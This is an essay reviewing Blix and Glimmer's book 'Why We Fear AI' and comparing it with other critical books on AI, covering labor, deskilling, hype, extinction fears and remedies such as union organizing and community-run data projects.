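Blix gave Convergence a hypothetical example in which AI offers "20% lower quality at 80% lower price". A buyer would then get four times as much quality per dollar, and producers of decent goods at middling prices would struggle to compete. The reply is strong because it means the argument about wages doesn't depend on settling whether AI is any good. But it doesn't answer Villarreal's objection, because showing that inferior goods can win a market doesn't show that AI's goods must be inferior.

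Some products also have no lower-quality version. People can still wear a shirt that lasts for only ten wears, but a mathematical proof that is 80% correct isn't a proof. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had failed to settle the conjecture for 80 years, so the disproof shows that AI can do more than make worse versions of what people already produce. It also fits badly with the book's introduction, where Blix and Glimmer describe language models as producing "contextually plausible continuations of text". AI may still make advertising copy and stock illustrations cheaper and worse, as happened with furniture, because a plausible result is often all the customer wants.

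Villarreal predicts that engineers will fix biased surveillance software. He says the left has a long history of mistaking a technology's temporary faults for its purpose, after which the state adopts the criticism and carries on. Blix's example of the State Department suggests that some faults will last, because officials who want foreign students to censor themselves benefit from the fear that mistakes cause and have little reason to pay for a more accurate model. Villarreal himself expects repairs only where there is pressure for them, as when a police force keeps losing lawsuits over false matches.

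## How does it compare with other critical books on AI?

Despite his complaints, Villarreal ranks *Why We Fear AI* above other left-wing theory on the subject. He thinks Blix and Glimmer's experience in linguistics and machine learning probably kept them from mistakes that other theorists make. His example is Matteo Pasquinelli's *The Eye of the Master* (Verso, 2023). He writes that such books "often fail to grasp basic facts about the technology", though he doesn't list any of Pasquinelli's errors. He thinks Blix and Glimmer's book is about as good as this kind of theory gets, but he wants a different kind.

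One reviewer on the Goodreads page for "Why We Fear AI" read it in 2025 right after Pasquinelli's book, which they called "a nice companion".

### Pasquinelli and Weatherby

The two books complement each other, because Pasquinelli writes mostly about where AI came from, and Blix and Glimmer about what it does to people now. Kohlbry (2024), in *Marc Kohlbry reviews The Eye of the Master*, explains that Pasquinelli traces computing back to the division of labor. People first split mental work into simple steps, and the Victorian inventor Charles Babbage then designed a machine to carry them out. Similarly, Pasquinelli says that Frank Rosenblatt, who invented an early neural network called the perceptron, was trying to automate the work of perceiving rather than copy the brain.

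Pasquinelli had also reached some of Blix and Glimmer's conclusions before them, including the connection between neural networks and Friedrich Hayek. Kohlbry reads Pasquinelli's book as suggesting that neural networks imitate the capitalist division of labor while hiding the cooperative work they draw on. Kirschenbaum, writing later in the same journal, thought Blix and Glimmer were perhaps the first to find a similar parallel between AI and capitalism.

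Blix and Glimmer are more original about fear and say more about work. Kohlbry's main reservation is that Pasquinelli prefers the history of ideas to the history of how employers have disciplined and managed workers. Pasquinelli lacks examples like Amazon's scoring of warehouse workers and the decline of the skilled machinist.

Kirschenbaum found a different homology in Leif Weatherby's *Language Machines* (2025). In *Matthew Kirschenbaum reviews Language Machines* (2025), he praises Weatherby for connecting the Transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, with a semiological theory of language. In such theories, a sign gets its meaning more from its relations to other signs than from the thing it refers to. An LLM learns how tokens, which are short pieces of text, relate to one another. Weatherby therefore thinks that language and computation share the same processes, and that LLMs make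 this visible for the first time.

Weatherby's homology between language models and language is compatible with Blix and Glimmer's between language models and capitalist companies, since a model could resemble both. But the books disagree about intention. As Kirschenbaum describes it, Weatherby treats a speaker's intention as a secondary property of language. Blix and Glimmer give it a much larger role, because they think readers put capital's will in the place of a chatbot's missing author. If Weatherby is right, the chatbot's text doesn't need an author to mean something, so no author is missing.

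Blix and Glimmer's argument can still hold despite this, because it concerns what readers do, and most readers will keep guessing what a speaker wants whichever theory of language is correct. But Weatherby's approach has one clear advantage, which is that it gives critics a reason to study what the models do with language. Villarreal finds that curiosity missing from the left.

### Does the criticism need AI to work badly?

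Hardly anyone has compared Blix and Glimmer with the better-known critics of AI. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote *AI Snake Oil* (2024) about what AI can and cannot do. In *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender, a co-author of the "stochastic parrots" paper, and the sociologist Alex Hanna attack AI hype. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) investigates OpenAI, and Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) is about the ideology of Silicon Valley. The table gives a rough comparison.

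| Book | Main source of talk about AI doom | Does the case need AI to work badly? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Why We Fear AI* | Life under capitalism, plus marketing | No | Stronger labor organizing |
| *AI Snake Oil* | Hype from companies, researchers and the press | Partly | Regulation and better evidence |
| *The AI Con* | Hype that makes AI's creators look powerful | Largely | Ridicule, regulation and worker protections |
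| *Empire of AI* | Beliefs and rivalries inside AI companies | No | Exposure and community-run alternatives |
| *More Everything Forever* | Silicon Valley's ideology | Partly | No longer waiting for technology to deliver the future |

*The AI Con* has reached far more readers than *Why We Fear AI*. It had 1,213 ratings on Goodreads, about 31 times as many, with a lower mean rating of 3.74. Publishers Weekly's review of *The AI Con* quotes Bender and Hanna's view that the AI project "has always been more fantasy than reality". One of their examples is the "driverless" taxi that usually needs help from a remote driver.

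In a September 2025 Goodreads review of Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con*, one reader recommended *Why We Fear AI* as an alternative that had worked better for them, along with Becker's book and Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI*. The reader couldn't tell whether Bender and Hanna believe AI will replace jobs. In one sentence they present Goldman Sachs as admitting that companies will save a fortune by replacing people, and in the next they call automated replacement a persistent myth.

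Blix and Glimmer's idea of deskilling shows how both sentences could be true. Another Goodreads reviewer retells an example from *The AI Con* in which a film studio has AI produce a script nobody would want to watch, then hires writers to rewrite the whole thing. The studio calls this work editing and pays the writers as editors, so it saves money even though AI hasn't replaced them. Bender and Hanna's example is an excellent case of deskilling, which Blix and Glimmer explain better.

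Criticism of AI that depends on its failures also goes out of date quickly. As early as September 2025, a hostile reviewer on Goodreads complained that Bender and Hanna described the technology as it was about two years earlier and left out models that reason step by step. Blix and Glimmer are less open to this criticism. The balance-sheet argument that Blix gave Convergence holds however much the technology improves, because better AI would give employers more reason to buy it.

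Narayanan and Kapoor limit the problem by separating kinds of AI. Their harshest criticism is for software that claims to predict how people's lives will go, such as who will commit a crime or do well in a job, and they are much kinder to chatbots. They mostly object that the predictive software is unreliable, but Blix's State Department example suggests that some institutions may accept unreliable predictions.

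Hao's book has reporting, which Blix and Glimmer's mostly lacks. In *AI will kill us/save us*, a joint review of Hao and of Bender and Hanna, Bishop says Hao conducted more than 150 interviews with over 90 current and former OpenAI executives and employees. Hao also traveled to meet data workers. One Kenyan worker had to review 15,000 pieces of text a month, including descriptions of child sexual abuse, so that OpenAI could build a filter for its models. Bishop spent 17 years at Appen, one of the data companies Hao criticizes, though in a different division. She says what she saw from a distance supports Hao's account.

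Blix and Glimmer see the labor hidden in AI as mainly that of everyone whose writing went into it. Hao's worker differs because he had an employer, who set his quota and could have treated him better. Hao also expects the devaluing of such workers to spread to everyone else. Blix and Glimmer make a similar forecast about wages, but Hao bases her prediction on people she has met.

Her reporting also deals with the fears of powerful people. Bishop retells her account of Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, worrying aloud to colleagues that someone might cut off his hand and use it on a palm scanner to steal the company's secrets. Because he was talking to colleagues rather than selling a product, the story counts against treating all frightened talk at AI companies as marketing. It fits Blix and Glimmer's claim that people in different positions have different nightmares. A warehouse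 worker might also fear AI, but probably not because of what thieves would do to get it.

Becker explains the same people by their ideas. In Nautilus' *Essential Reading in an Era of AI Doomsaying* (2026), Shannon Vallor, who also endorsed Blix and Glimmer's book, recommends Becker for tracing Silicon Valley's "apocalyptic and messianic fantasies" to authoritarian and antihumanist thinking. She was struck by Becker's memory of how *Star Trek* helped convince him as a child that technology would deliver the future. A manager's interest in protecting a salary doesn't explain that childhood belief, so Becker's history gives some support to Villarreal, who thinks the fear of runaway AI began among science-minded teenagers. Blix and Glimmer offer more on why the story later appealed to people who had never visited the forums where it began.

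### What should anyone do about it?

Blix and Glimmer are weakest on remedies. The Goodreads reader who objected to their treatment of Geoffrey Hinton found only one concrete recommendation in the book, to build the power of labor, "which, great, we should have already been doing". The reader's explanation is that if Blix and Glimmer got down to specifics, they would end up agreeing with the people who fear extinction that governments should regulate AI heavily or halt research, and would find this awkward.

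That explanation is a guess about motives, which is what the reader dislikes in the book. The complaint itself is a little unfair, since the introduction mentions the Hollywood writers' contracts, which are as specific as any regulation. But a union contract protects only the people it covers, not a foreign student whose posts the State Department is scanning.

The other critics offer more of an alternative. According to Bishop, Hao's book and Bender and Hanna's book both end with Te Hiku Media, a Māori-led organization that built speech recognition for the Māori language. The speakers consented to the use of their recordings, and a license protects the community's rights over the data. This model is attractive and is a practical way to address Blix and Glimmer's worry about enclosure, but it is harder to see how it would stop a large employer from cutting wages.

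Activists seem to treat these books as parts of one reading list. *Resisting AI, and Intersession Readings* (2025) reports that the AI Skeptics Reading Group had just finished *The AI Con* and was moving on to Dan McQuillan's *Resisting AI*. *Why We Fear AI, introduction* (2026), the group's newsletter of 10 March, shows it starting Blix and Glimmer's book, with Rua Williams's *Disabling Intelligences* to follow. The same newsletter asked members in Michigan to help unseat a university regent who supported a data center, a more specific goal than the one recommendation the Goodreads reader found in Blix and Glimmer's book.

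### Doctorow, Tarnoff and Lovely

The book closest in spirit to Blix and Glimmer's is *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, by the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow, which came out in June 2026. Doctorow starts from the "centaur", a person whom a machine assists. A reverse centaur has to assist the machine. The publisher's description, reproduced in Progressive Geographies' *Cory Doctorow, The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (2026), gives the examples of a warehouse worker packing shelves without breaks and a programmer reviewing impossible amounts of AI-produced code.

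Solove (2026), in *Cory Doctorow’s The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Life After AI*, quotes Doctorow's explanation of why people disagree so sharply about whether AI is useful. Those who swear it is worse than useless had it imposed on them, and those who love it decided for themselves when to use it. This is a finer distinction than class, because two programmers with the same job title and salary can have opposite experiences of the same tool if one has a boss who counts how often they use it.

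Doctorow is blunter than Blix and Glimmer about extinction. ICWA's review, *Who serves whom?*, reports his view that hype and doom are part of the same sales pitch, and that the real threat is executives who want to cut costs and weaken organized labor. He doesn't take up Blix and Glimmer's more interesting question of why the pitch works on people with nothing to sell.

Doctorow's argument also depends more on AI disappointing its investors. He told Salon (2026) that the only solution is to pop the AI bubble and salvage what is useful. Washington Monthly's *Cory Doctorow Is Making Peace with AI* (2026) adds that he expects no mass unemployment and doubts that AI agents will spread as widely as promised, partly because companies won't let outside software collect their prices. The largest AI companies already sell agents that shop for their users, so his forecast about agents may not hold,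 but his question about whom a machine serves will still be a good one even if the bubble never pops.

Some critics on the left take the technology more seriously without expecting it to kill anyone. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence Anyway?*, Tarnoff (2026) criticizes "AI deflationists" who treat every dispute about LLMs as one between honest critics and OpenAI's marketing department. Like Blix and Glimmer, he stresses that AI's own makers can't fully explain it. Blix and Glimmer connect this to a long history of companies taking knowledge away from workers, while Tarnoff thinks LLMs are simply strange and compares them to Frankenstein's monster, which people made but couldn't control. He therefore proposes containment, which would restrict AI to certain areas of life. Lawmakers could enact this policy, and it follows from the opacity that Blix and Glimmer describe at length.

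The journalist Garrison Lovely goes further in *Obsolete*, also from 2026, which treats the replacement of workers and the risk of extinction as parts of one problem, the AI industry's attempt to make people unnecessary. He had answered Blix and Glimmer's central idea before their book came out, in a February 2024 post titled *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk*. He writes there that when his left-wing friends tell him "capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence, it's not exactly reassuring". Someone who believes an uncontrollable system already runs the world has little reason to be calm about companies building another. Lovely thinks the important division is between people who want to make AI more profitable and people who want to make it more human.

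According to OR Books' page for *Obsolete*, Lovely offers a plan for deciding AI's future democratically. On his own website for the book, Lovely quotes praise from Vox, Publishers Weekly and an editor at *Compact*, a much wider range of outlets than *Why We Fear AI* has attracted. There is no sign so far that he or Doctorow discusses Blix and Glimmer.

Still, a review of Lovely's book contains one of the best illustrations of Blix and Glimmer's argument. The review, Christopher Webb's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (Jacobin, 2026), opens with a friend, a software engineer who has come to dread the question "Why don't you just give it to Claude?" at work. Claude usually solves the problem within minutes, which doesn't bother him, but he minds that his colleagues no longer see him as an authority. This is only one man's story, and he is afraid of losing his standing, not of being killed.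 But it is the professional's fear of falling that Blix and Glimmer describe, and their own passage about it gives no such example of someone who feels it.
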